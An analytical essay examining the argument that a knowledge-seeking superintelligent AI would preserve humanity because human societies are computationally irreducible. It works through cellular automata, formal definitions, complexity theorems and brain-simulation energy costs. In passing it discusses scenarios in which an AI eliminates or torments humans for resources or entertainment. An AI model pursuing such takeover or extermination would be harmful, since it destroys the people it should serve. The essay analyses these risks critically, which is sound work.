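# Computational irreducibility and whether an AI that seeks information would keep the real world running

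## The argument that an AI would need the real world

A superintelligent AI might keep human beings and ecosystems alive because it could learn things from them that it could not learn any other way. Supporters of this argument start from an AI that wants to know as much as possible. They say the only way to find out what a human society or living system will do is to go through every step, and a simulation good enough to replace the real thing would take at least as many resources. An AI that destroyed humanity would then lose a source of information that it could not rebuild with fewer resources. The argument relies on computational irreducibility, physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram's term for the property of a process whose later states nobody can work out with much less effort than running it. If the argument holds, it offers some protection even from an AI that has no affection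 for humans.

Any process can be described as a series of states. In a game of billiards, the state at one moment is the position and speed of every ball, and the laws of motion determine each following state until the balls stop. The state of a forest or a city includes where each organism is, what it has eaten, and what each inhabitant remembers and intends, though nobody could write it all down. A simulation is a second process, usually on a computer, whose states represent those of the first. It can leave out a great deal, as a weather forecast does when it tracks temperature, pressure and wind in large blocks of air and ignores the molecules. Some processes hardly need simulating. An astronomer can find where a planet will be in a hundred years by putting the date into a formula, without calculating its position in the years between.

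In this debate, a superintelligent AI is a system far more capable than any human at reasoning, planning and invention. Almost anything it might want to do with the Earth would take matter and energy. Computers need metals, silicon, power and cooling. Living things occupy land and sunlight, and their atoms have other uses. An AI could therefore do away with them without any hostility, much as people clear a wood to build a road. Even an AI that only wants to learn needs materials to build computers and instruments. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that leaving humans in place is worth more to a curious machine than anything else it could do with the space they take up, not just that it would find them interesting.

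### Humans as data

The fullest statement of the argument is Tom Dekan's forum post *AI Needs Us?* Dekan assumes that a superintelligent AI would want to maximise its knowledge, and gives his reasons only in a note at the end. He writes that such an AI would by definition have solved most of its instrumental goals (the things it pursues as means to something else), so its core incentive might simply be to learn, and that knowledge would bring it more power than destruction would. He then draws on Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory. A city map may show every street and building and still leave out nearly everything about the city, and the only complete map would be the city itself. In Dekan's account, humanity is the territory and any model the AI has of humanity is a map.

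The comparison proves little on its own. Every map omits something, and people use maps because the omissions seldom matter to them. Dekan draws on information theory, Wolfram's work and chaos theory to argue that such omissions would matter to an AI.

The argument from information theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print the digit 7 a million times, but a program that prints a million random digits usually can't be much shorter than the list itself. Dekan suggests that a human life, treated as data, may lie near the random end, so that an AI could capture it fully only by recreating every atom and neuron. He then cites Wolfram's argument that the only way to know what the weather will do is to let it run, and that the same is true of certain cellular automata (rows or grids of cells, each of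 which changes at every step by one fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbours). Dekan thinks humans are likely to belong to the same class. On chaos, he cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting the ninth collision in a series of billiard ball collisions requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing next to the table, and that predicting the fifty-sixth requires allowing for every elementary particle in the universe.

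These considerations differ more than Dekan acknowledges. Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a program is, while irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to run. Wolfram's favourite examples are tiny programs with irreducible behaviour, so a system can have a short description and still have no shortcut. Chaos is largely a matter of measurement. A computer could run the billiard game at any speed and still get the real ball's path wrong, because nobody knows the starting positions exactly enough. Of the three, chaos probably supports Dekan's argument most, since it explains why even an AI with unlimited computing power would have to look at the real table to learn where the real ball went. However, it doesn't show that a simulated game would teach the AI less about billiards.

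Dekan also borrows a moral argument from the novelist Iain M. Banks. To behave as people do, simulated people might have to think and suffer, and switching off the simulation would then amount to killing them. This would matter to an AI with scruples, but for one that cares only about knowledge, the only relevant part is Dekan's additional point that ending the simulation could erase valuable data.

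Dekan also considers the objection that an AI could make do with an approximate model, or with statistics about large numbers of people. He concedes that it could for routine tasks, but argues that a small, unforeseen invention or a cultural shift may make a decent model inaccurate, and that rare events often shape complex systems. This shows that an AI without humans would be ignorant of some things, but not how much it would mind, and readers of the post pressed him on that point. One commenter observed that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so by the same reasoning an AI bent on learning would build ever larger computers to do so, with human atoms among the raw materials. Dekan answered that a superintelligent AI must value learning about things of increasing complexity, and would therefore prefer humanity to pi. This changes his assumption from an AI that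 wants knowledge of any kind to one that wants knowledge of complex things, and he gives no reason why every superintelligence would be like that.

Another commenter agreed that an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but said it would no longer need them once the calibration had succeeded. Dekan doubted that the calibration could succeed. They disagree about how good a model can get, and neither a proverb about maps nor the definition of Kolmogorov complexity will settle that.

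*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, a blog post by damianreloaded101 (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of new evidence. It argues that an AI learns most from evidence about the things it is least confident about. Human behaviour could keep surprising the AI in a way that data from its own models could not, because the AI's own processes do not fully determine what humans do. The post therefore calls humans a "high-entropy data source". But high entropy means only that the next item is hard to predict, which is also true of the clicks of a Geiger counter beside a lump of uranium. The argument still needs a reason why human surprises would be worth more to the AI than those clicks.

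### Musk's curious AI

The best-known advocate of something like this view is Elon Musk, though his reasoning is different. In a Twitter Spaces talk in July 2023, he said that the purpose of his AI company, xAI, was to understand the universe, and that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" one. Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* his theory that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity. Shin was not fully reassured. She recalled a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer also finds humans interesting, but destroys the human race except for five people, whom it torments for its own entertainment.

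Musk was still making the case two and a half years later, in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison published on 5 February 2026 as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. He called the continued expansion of humanity a corollary of xAI's mission, because anyone curious about the universe will want to know where humanity goes next. He described Mars as "kind of boring" by comparison. He argued that an AI that eliminated people would gain only a few extra robots, and would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how humanity might evolve. Patel objected that an AI might be able to make something more interesting than humans out of the same atoms.

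Musk's argument does not depend on irreducibility. He claims that humanity's future is interesting and that an AI which killed everyone would miss it, not that simulating humanity would be impossible or impractical. Later in the same conversation he even entertains the theory that our own world is a simulation whose operators would end it if it bored them, which presupposes that a simulation can contain a humanity worth watching. Musk adds a specific object of curiosity to Dekan's case, which is what this humanity will actually do. He does not say whether an AI that could watch a good copy would still care about the original. He also conflates understanding the universe with observing as much of interest as possible. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that these are different goals, and an AI might act very differently depending on which it had.

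Musk told Patel that his theory gave only probabilities, and that he did not expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. He also said that he would tell Grok, xAI's AI model, not to forget to expand human consciousness, an instruction that would be unnecessary if curiosity alone would lead an AI to do this. When Patel remarked that humans have not spread chimpanzees in trying to understand the universe, Musk replied that humans have created protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. Elsewhere in the interview, he describes human civilisation expanding, which is much more than survival in a protected zone.

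### What Wolfram concludes

Dekan's argument borrows Wolfram's concept of irreducibility but draws different conclusions from it. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, uses irreducibility mostly to explain why humans will be unable to foresee what AIs do. He argues that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI will never do anything bad, because nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules in advance. Dekan applies the concept to what an AI can foresee about humans. This is consistent with Wolfram's view that the limit binds machines as much as people. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram writes that neither humans nor any AI they create can expect to "jump ahead" systematically of an irreducible system. Dekan himself adds the claim that an AI would therefore want to keep the system in existence.

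Wolfram expects a "civilization of AIs" that runs much as nature does, through processes that people cannot readily predict, and he thinks people will live alongside it as they live with the weather. He allows for surprises, perhaps some AI counterpart of a hurricane or an ice age, and thinks the most humans can do is build their civilisation so that such things do not fundamentally matter to it. He gives no assurance that AIs will not wipe humanity out. He says nature could do that too, though it seems to have reached some kind of equilibrium, and AIs are new and may be different. He does take some comfort from irreducibility, because it means that no computational system can be best at everything, so in the long run there will be an "ecosystem" of AIs without a single winner. He adds that the present centralisation of AI carries some danger in the meantime, and that AIs may inherit from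 humans a drive to win. Even the long-run claim is open to doubt, because an AI would not have to be best at every conceivable task to overpower everyone else on one planet.

In Wolfram's picture, humans still choose which computations are worth pursuing. There will always be more than anyone can carry out, and people choose among them based on their biological and cultural history. Wolfram does not describe humans as a source of data, and some of his views count against that idea. He thinks that brains specialise in "fundamentally shallow computations" and that computers will surely one day emulate at least the essence of what brains do. He also denies that humans are computationally special. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. In a more recent interview, The Trajectory's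 *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist?*, he describes intelligence as one expression of a computational universe that includes weather and geology. If irreducibility alone gave an AI a reason to preserve humans, it would therefore give the AI the same reason to preserve every thunderstorm.

A defender of the argument can still draw on the essay. Wolfram attributes irreducibility to the dynamics of societies as well as to nature, and many brains that each do shallow computations could still make up an irreducible society. He also holds that their particular history sets humans apart. He presumably stands by the essay, since he reissued it as an ebook in the summer of 2026 under the same title, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2026), and with the same section headings.

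In November 2024 Stephen Wolfram spent more than four hours discussing the dangers of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because its goals are likely to diverge from human values. According to the podcast's own summary, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledges potential risks but questions whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a listener's account, mentions remarks on irreducibility throughout the discussion and Wolfram's comment that he regards the universe as smarter than he is. Neither account attributes to him the idea that an AI would preserve humanity to study it. That idea would also be hard to reconcile with his doubt about goals, because it requires an AI with a strong and lasting goal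 of learning.

### The five premises

The argument that Dekan and Musk together make is loose, and one can accept parts of it without the rest. It has five premises.

1. The AI seeks information: learning about the world is its goal, or a large part of its goal.
2. Humans and ecosystems are computationally irreducible.
3. So no simulation yields the information for less than the real process costs.
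4. The information is worth more to the AI than any other use of the same resources.
5. Getting the information means keeping humans and ecosystems running much as they are.

If all five premises hold, an information-seeking AI would keep the real world running. Dekan bases his argument for premise 1 on his view of what superintelligence is. Musk mostly argues that somebody should build an AI that satisfies premise 1, rather than predicting that AI will satisfy it.

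The argument depends heavily on the inference marked by "so" in premise 3. Irreducibility is a claim about how many steps a process takes, not about the resources each step uses or whether nerve cells and leaves use fewer than some other arrangement of matter could. A critic can therefore grant that every human society is irreducible and still deny that running it in the real world takes the fewest resources. Dekan's defender could appeal to chaos and reply that, whatever resources the steps take, a simulation with slightly wrong starting data will drift away from the humanity that exists. Observation is then the only source of facts about that humanity, though this helps the argument only if those are the facts the AI wants.

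Premise 4 is a comparison, and the objection about pi applies directly to it. Musk's remark about the few extra robots also helps the argument most here. An AI with the resources of many star systems might give up very little by leaving one planet alone, and in that case even slightly valuable information could be reason enough to do so.

As for premise 5, an AI could strongly want real humans without wanting the world they live in now. One commenter on Dekan's post imagined "physical simulations" in the style of the film *The Truman Show*, with real people living on thousands of planets where the sky is fake beyond a certain distance. An AI that built these could accept the first four premises and still have little reason to leave the Earth as it found it.

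## What computational irreducibility says

Premise 2 is that humans and ecosystems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after n steps with substantially less work than running all n steps. No one can write down the rule that takes a forest or a city from one moment to the next, so the clearest examples of irreducibility come from systems whose rule can be written in one line.

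### Rule 90 and rule 30

The simplest cellular automata have a single row of black and white cells, so each cell has two neighbours. A cell and its neighbours can be coloured in eight ways. A rule sets the cell's next colour for each of these, so there are 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rows run 1, 101, 10001, 1010101, 100000001. This is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black, even numbers in white, and an extra white cell between neighbouring numbers. The first cell's influence moves one place left or right at each step, and two influences that reach the same cell cancel out, so a cell is black if an odd number of routes lead to it. A route with k steps right and n − k steps left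 ends 2k − n places to the right of the start. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), which counts the ways of choosing k things out of n.

So the colour of any cell is the parity of a binomial coefficient, and a test due to Édouard Lucas gives the parity without calculating the coefficient. When n and k are written in binary, one above the other, C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in k lines up with a 1 in n. For the cell 28 places to the left of the centre at step 100, 2k − 100 = −28, so k = 36. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 36 is 0100100. Both 1s of 36 line up with 1s of 100, so the cell is black. For the cell 26 places to the left, k is 37, or 0100101, whose last 1 lines up with a 0, so that cell is white. Running the rule for 100 steps takes about 10,000 cell updates, because the row gets two cells wider at each step. Running it for a million steps takes about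 a trillion updates, while the test compares twenty pairs of digits.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. From one black cell, the left side of the pattern settles into regular stripes, but the column directly below the first cell looks random. If p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells, the new cell is the parity of p + q + r + qr. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, points out that without the product qr this would be rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. In rule 150, one can even work out the column next to the centre by writing the step number in binary and checking whether the number of zeros at the end is even or odd. The product in rule 30 makes the influences depend on one another, so one can't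 add them up separately and counting routes no longer helps.

Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of rule 30: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. The third question is one way of asking whether rule 30 is irreducible. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram is sure that somebody could improve on this, because only a small fraction of the conceivable patches of cells can occur in the pattern, but he suspects that no method takes fewer than about n steps.

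Wolfram's evidence is that he has looked for a pattern in the column and not found one. Among the first billion cells, black outnumbers white by only about 50,000, and he has found no significant departure from randomness in his statistical tests. He also tried and failed to find a neural network that would predict the column. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he found another automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for two hundred steps and then, after step 251, keeps the same colour for at least a million steps.

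The prize questions were still open in September 2026. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives new ways to represent the rule 30 pattern. These don't answer the questions, but the paper does rule out some very simple shortcuts. It shows that a finite-state machine that reads the binary digits of n from right to left and gives the colour of rule 30's nth centre cell would need at least 8,191 states. The mathematician Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Whether a single column can is still undecided, according to *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026).

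We can now infer less from a problem being unsolved than we once could. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. People have failed for forty years to find a shortcut for rule 30, but this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would find. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, remark that Wolfram does not seem to take a position on whether irreducible processes have no shortcut or only no known shortcut. They think his principle can be read to mean only that no shortcut is known. The argument about AI requires that no shortcut exists, because humans' failure to find one would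 not in itself give an AI a reason to keep them running.

### From the intuition to a definition

Wolfram proposed computational irreducibility in the early 1980s. Informally, it means that the only way to learn a system's nth state is to go through all the states before it. He was arguing against an assumption he saw throughout the mathematical sciences, that anyone with the right model and enough cleverness can predict a system with much less work than the system itself does. A formula gives the motion of two bodies that orbit each other, but nobody has found a comparable one for three bodies. Wolfram suspected that many systems have no such formula.

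Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, found the informal definition too fragile. A program could run rule 30 with all the colours swapped, then swap them back in the last row. It would get the right answer without going through the earlier states of rule 30. Taken literally, the definition would then make rule 30 reducible, even though the program saves no work.

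Defining irreducibility by speed alone would leave out the idea that the intermediate steps are necessary. The digits of pi show that speed and the need for intermediate steps are separate matters. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them, but according to Wolfram, his method still takes at least about n steps because it needs such precise arithmetic.

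A definition also has to cover every n at once, because for any single n the fastest program is one that already contains the answer and prints it. Writing that program requires knowing the answer, so Zwirn and Delahaye consider only programs that give the right state for any n they receive. They work with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes, one symbol at a time.

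Their definition starts from a machine that reaches the nth state by writing out the first state, the second, the third and so on, as a plain simulation does. Such a machine is efficient if no other machine that writes out all the states is faster by more than a constant factor. An approximation of such a machine writes out intermediate results r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, which need not be the true states, but a second program can quickly turn each rᵢ into the true state i. The rule 30 program with swapped colours is an approximation because the second program only has to swap the colours back. A process is irreducible if every machine that computes all its states is an approximation of a step-by-step simulation, which means that every method has to follow roughly the same path as the process itself.

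In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye counted a translation as quick only if it took a vanishing share of the average time per step. Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) relaxed this limit to about the time of an average step. No translation for a typical automaton could meet a stricter limit, since just writing out the nth row takes about that long. Zwirn also separated processes that require the full path for every n from those that require it only for infinitely many n. A process that gives a hard-to-compute result at each odd step and a 1 at each even step would belong to the second group.

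Zwirn and Delahaye prove from the definition that no program can compute the nth state of an irreducible process faster than an efficient step-by-step simulation, apart from a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes the nth state writes out intermediate results that a second program can translate into the true states. If each result is translated as it is written, the combined program writes out all the true states. Each translation takes no longer than an average step of the original run, so the n translations increase the total time by at most a constant factor. No program that writes out all the states can be faster than the efficient simulation, apart from a constant factor, so the original program can't be either.

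The theorem gives the consequences of irreducibility without identifying any irreducible process. Zwirn writes in *Explaining Emergence* (2023) that no one has yet proved that irreducible functions exist. In 2011, he and Delahaye listed candidates that included rule 30, rule 110, the prime numbers and the powers of two. The powers of two were a poor choice, because six squarings lead from 2 to 2⁶⁴ and skip most of the powers in between. Zwirn himself described the same trick for powers of three in 2013. He also assumes that each process he considers has a best possible program. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have none, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Zwirn replies that these problems are artificial and that natural ones probably don't behave like this.

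### What is proved about computation in general

Zwirn and Delahaye draw on several standard theorems about Turing machines, including the linear speed-up theorem. Under this theorem, if a machine does a job in f(n) steps, then for any fraction ε, however small, another machine can do it in εf(n) + n steps by packing many symbols into one and handling them together. This is why a constant factor can't count as a shortcut. Running rule 30 a thousand times faster by handling whole blocks of cells doesn't affect its irreducibility, and neither does running the same steps on a faster computer.

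The number of steps needed also depends on the type of machine. A machine with one tape takes about n³ steps to run a typical elementary automaton for n steps, because it has to move back and forth between the old row and the new one. With two tapes, it takes about n². Extra tapes can at best reduce the number of steps to about its square root.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need long computations. If g(n) grows faster than the logarithm of n, two-tape machines can solve some problems in f(n)g(n) steps that they cannot solve in f(n) steps. For example, two-tape machines can compute some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps.

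The time hierarchy theorem also limits how much a universal machine can be sped up. A universal machine can run the program of any other machine, much as an ordinary computer can, and a good one is slower than the machines it imitates only by a factor of about log n. It cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n on every program, because some functions that need more than n² steps could then be computed in n² steps, which would contradict the theorem. The factor log² n is small for long computations. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 400 at a million steps and 1,600 at a trillion.

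No shortcut can therefore work for every program. This is the firmest support for Wolfram's idea, and it does not depend on any unproven conjecture. But a particular program may still have a shortcut. For example, a universal machine can run rule 90, which has one.

Rule 110 connects these theorems to cellular automata. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. His proof uses compact structures in the rule's pattern to build a system already known to be universal. A shortcut for rule 110 that worked for every starting row would therefore face a similar but weaker limit, because translating a program into rule 110 adds steps. As Wolfram notes, universality only means that suitable starting rows exist. It doesn't establish how hard it is to predict what follows from a particular row, such as one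 with a single black cell. He thinks that rule 30 is universal too, but has no obvious way of proving it.

Computer scientists have also shown that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. If a huge number of processors working in parallel could quickly predict later states of rule 110, they could therefore quickly solve every problem in P. The conjecture that they can't, called P ≠ NC, is unproved. Even a proof would not rule out smaller savings, such as doing n² steps' worth of work in n steps.

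### The billiard table

Predicting the path of Berry's billiard balls takes very little computation, although Dekan's *AI Needs Us?* presents them as an example of complexity that even a superintelligence might be unable to deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that each collision multiplies any error in the ball's path by ten. After nine collisions, the error is a billion times larger. To predict the fifty-sixth collision to a few decimal places, one would have to know the starting position to about sixty. An ordinary computer could calculate fifty-six collisions with sixty-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. But nobody knows the starting position to sixty digits, or everything that disturbs the ball along the way.

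Chaos makes small errors in the starting state grow, while irreducibility concerns the number of steps needed to work out a later state. A chaotic process can still have a perfect shortcut. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole part. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step. In binary, however, doubling just moves the digits one place to the left, so the state after n steps is the starting number without its first n digits. Rule 30's starting state is known exactly, but nobody knows a shortcut for it. Zenil and colleagues stress that automata of this kind are hard to predict because we don't know of shortcuts for them, not because of measurement or sensitivity to small errors.

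Irreducibility gives an AI a reason to run a process, but only something like chaos makes it necessary to observe the original. An AI that wants the millionth row of rule 30 can run the rule itself, so it gains nothing by watching somebody else's computer produce the row, unless watching takes fewer resources. To find out where a real billiard ball went, it would have to observe that ball.

### Random, undecidable and incompressible

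Rule 30 drew attention because its behaviour looks random, but random-looking behaviour is not a reliable sign of irreducibility. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, consists of the positive whole numbers written in order after the decimal point. In the long run, every block of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random sequence. Yet its thousandth digit can be worked out by hand without writing out the 999 before it. The one-digit and two-digit numbers take up the first 189 places, and the 270 numbers from 100 to 369 take up the next 810. The thousandth digit is therefore the first digit of 370, which is 3.

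A theorem about rule 30 has a similar limitation. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if a fair coin decides the colour of every cell in the starting row, each later cell is black with probability one half. But the proof applies to every rule under which a change in the left-hand neighbour always changes the outcome. Rule 90 is such a rule and has a shortcut, so the theorem doesn't show that rule 30 lacks one. The theorem also doesn't cover the pattern that grows from one black cell.

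Computational irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to answer a finite question, such as what state a system will be in after a thousand steps. It differs from undecidability, which concerns questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, usually about what a process will do if it goes on for ever. The best-known example of undecidability among automata is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a two-dimensional grid live or die according to the number of their living neighbours. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, but the state after a thousand steps can be computed by running them.

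In other cases the distant future is easier to predict than the near future. Langton's ant is an imaginary insect that walks over a grid of black and white squares, turning and recolouring squares by a fixed rule. Zwirn describes how it wanders in an apparently random way for about 10,000 steps and then repeats the same 104 steps indefinitely, moving away in a straight line. Nobody knows how to predict this repetition from the rule without running it. But once the repetition has begun, simple arithmetic gives the ant's position at any later step.

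Dekan's argument relies most on incompressibility in Kolmogorov's sense. Most data are incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Dekan suggests that a human life may also be incompressible, then immediately says that human society may be irreducible, as though that were the same claim.

Computational irreducibility and incompressibility are independent. The millionth row of rule 30 has about two million cells, but it is highly compressible because a program of a few lines can produce it from the rule, the single black starting cell and the number one million, which takes up twenty bits. Even so, nobody knows a quick way to compute the row. By contrast, a program that contains two million random bits and prints them is about as long as its output, but it does almost no computation. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define irreducibility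 through Kolmogorov complexity, by requiring each state to be more complex than its step number by some fixed amount. They dropped this definition because it would count an automaton as irreducible even if it only added a black cell at each end of the row at every step. They also rejected definitions based on logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of how long the shortest program for something takes to run.

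So the step from incompressible to irreducible fails as Dekan states it. He could still argue that a human life is incompressible because chance events keep adding details that nobody could have predicted. An AI would then need to observe the life to have a full record of it, but because it lacked data, not because the computation took many steps.

### Are humans and ecosystems irreducible?

Nobody has proved that any function is irreducible, let alone a person, a society or an ecosystem. For living things, the question is difficult even to state, because the formal definition applies to a process with an exact rule, an exact starting state, numbered steps and no outside input. A forest has no obvious division into steps, and wind, sunlight and migrating birds reach it all the time.

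Zwirn also thinks that we know virtually nothing about the rules that a simulation of life or consciousness would have to follow. He contrasts this with water, where physicists know the laws that govern the atoms but can't derive many of the properties, mainly because it would take too much calculation. He nevertheless concludes that life and consciousness, like his automata, have no algorithm that skips the intermediate steps. He may be right, but he has just described proving this for any function as an open problem, so his conclusion about life is a conjecture too.

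I think the best case for premise 2 comes from universality.

Human history can contain any computation a computer can carry out, because people can follow any set of instructions and human societies are full of computers. Suppose a town agrees to build a bridge only if the millionth cell in the centre column of rule 30 is black. Predicting whether the town will build the bridge means finding the colour of that cell, so if rule 30 has no shortcut, neither does this part of the town's history. Since a society can run any program, the result about universal machines suggests that no method could predict every possible society with much less work than the computations inside it take.

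The fact that networks of genes and nerve cells also process information is not enough to extend this to ecosystems, because universality only concerns what a system could do from a suitable starting state. A meadow that could in principle carry out any computation may mostly carry out easy ones. Similarly, most people never make a decision that depends on the millionth cell of a cellular automaton, and Wolfram himself holds that brains specialise in shallow computations.

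A process can also look irreducible because of how someone describes it. Zwirn cites work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with predictable rules and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. He notes that it would be more telling to take one of Wolfram's supposedly irreducible automata and find an equivalent description that has a shortcut. Nobody can rule out that living systems have such a description. Some apparently irreducible automata also become predictable when one merges groups of cells and ignores fine detail.

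The town with the bridge also shows how small the irreducible part of a process may be. To predict the decision, an AI would have to find the colour of one cell in rule 30, which takes at most about a trillion cell updates. It could ignore the weather, the air molecules and the townspeople's digestion. This would take far less computation than following every atom in the town, even if nobody could skip any steps of rule 30.

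## What a full-detail simulation would cost

An AI can predict whether the town will build its bridge while leaving out almost everything in the town, because it knows in advance which details matter. For most of human life, it wouldn't know. A half-heard word can change the course of a quarrel, and a mutation that rearranges a few dozen atoms can start an epidemic. To be sure of including everything important, an AI would need a full-detail simulation, a computation that reproduces every part of a process down to a stated physical level, such as atoms. Premise 3, that no simulation yields the information using fewer resources than the real process, is most plausible for simulations of this kind.

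### One brain, atom by atom

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so it contains about 10²⁶ atoms. The usual way to simulate atoms is molecular dynamics. The program stores a position and a velocity for each atom, calculates the forces that other atoms exert on it, moves it accordingly, and repeats. Each step has to be short enough to follow the fastest motions, the vibrations of hydrogen atoms, so it covers only about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating one second of a brain therefore takes about 10¹⁵ updates for each of 10²⁶ atoms, or 10⁴¹ updates.

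If each update erases one bit of information, which takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, a simulation that kept pace with the real brain would need about 3 × 10²⁰ watts. The brain itself uses about 20 watts. One simulated brain would need well over a thousand times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun's whole output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, would power roughly a million simulated brains. Eight billion would need the output of about six thousand suns, and simulating the rest of people's bodies and their surroundings would take even more.

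One erased bit per update is a low estimate, because in practice each update takes at least hundreds of arithmetic operations on long numbers, and ordinary hardware erases bits in all of them. Molecular dynamics also simplifies the physics. It usually treats atoms as balls joined by springs and leaves out the electrons, so in its standard form it can't follow a chemical reaction. Treating the electrons exactly would take an ordinary computer far more work, because the list of numbers that describes a general quantum state doubles in length with every two-state particle added. For three hundred such particles, the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

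The simulation would need a great deal of matter as well as energy. Storing each atom's position and velocity as six 32-bit numbers takes 192 bits. Even a memory that stored one bit in each of its own atoms would weigh about as much as two hundred brains. A more compact encoding would reduce this, but probably not to the weight of the brain being simulated.

### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing a bit at IBM in 1961. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The laws that govern individual particles never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference must survive outside the bit. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. The least heat that can carry it away is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's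 constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A colder computer could therefore use less energy. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, the simulated brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, which is still nearly twenty times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A more serious objection is that Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing anything. It keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards until the record is blank again. Simulations of atoms suit this method especially well, because the laws of motion in molecular dynamics work equally well in both directions. Given the positions and velocities at one step, a suitable program can recover those at the step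 before, so it needs no extra record. A defender of premise 3 therefore can't claim that 10²⁰ watts is a physical lower bound for every possible machine.

The gap is still very large. To simulate a brain on 20 watts, a computer could use only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ joules for each update, about 10¹⁹ times less than Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Reversible circuits generally waste less energy per step when they run more slowly, so a machine would need more of them to keep up with a real brain. It would also have to correct errors, which erases bits. A superintelligence might close much of the gap, but it would have to close all of it to make premise 3 false at the level of atoms.

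### Why there is no general way to skip ahead

The calculation counts every femtosecond, so a method that skipped most of them would change the result. Theorems about universal machines show that no shortcut works for every program, and a similar theorem applies to quantum physics.

A quantum system's Hamiltonian describes its energies and interactions, and determines how its state changes over time. The Hamiltonian can be written as a table of numbers, and physicists call the table sparse if each row has only a few nonzero entries. In 2007, Berry, Ahokas and colleagues proved in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians* that no general method, even on a quantum computer, can simulate such systems with work that grows more slowly than the simulated time.

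Their proof uses a system whose motion amounts to counting. Imagine two parallel tracks with N links, and a list of N bits. Where a bit is 0, both tracks run straight on, and where it is 1, they cross over. A particle starts on the upper track, and the strengths of the links are such that at a known moment it is certain to be at the far end. It will be on the upper track if the list contains an even number of 1s, and on the lower track if the number is odd. Anyone who can simulate the particle therefore learns whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Earlier work had shown that even a quantum computer must look up at least N/2 of the bits to find this out with reasonable reliability. Each look at the Hamiltonian's table reveals at most two bits, so the simulation has to consult the table at least N/4 times. The simulated time also grows in proportion to N. (Time here means the duration multiplied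 by the size of the Hamiltonian, because a system with larger energies changes faster.)

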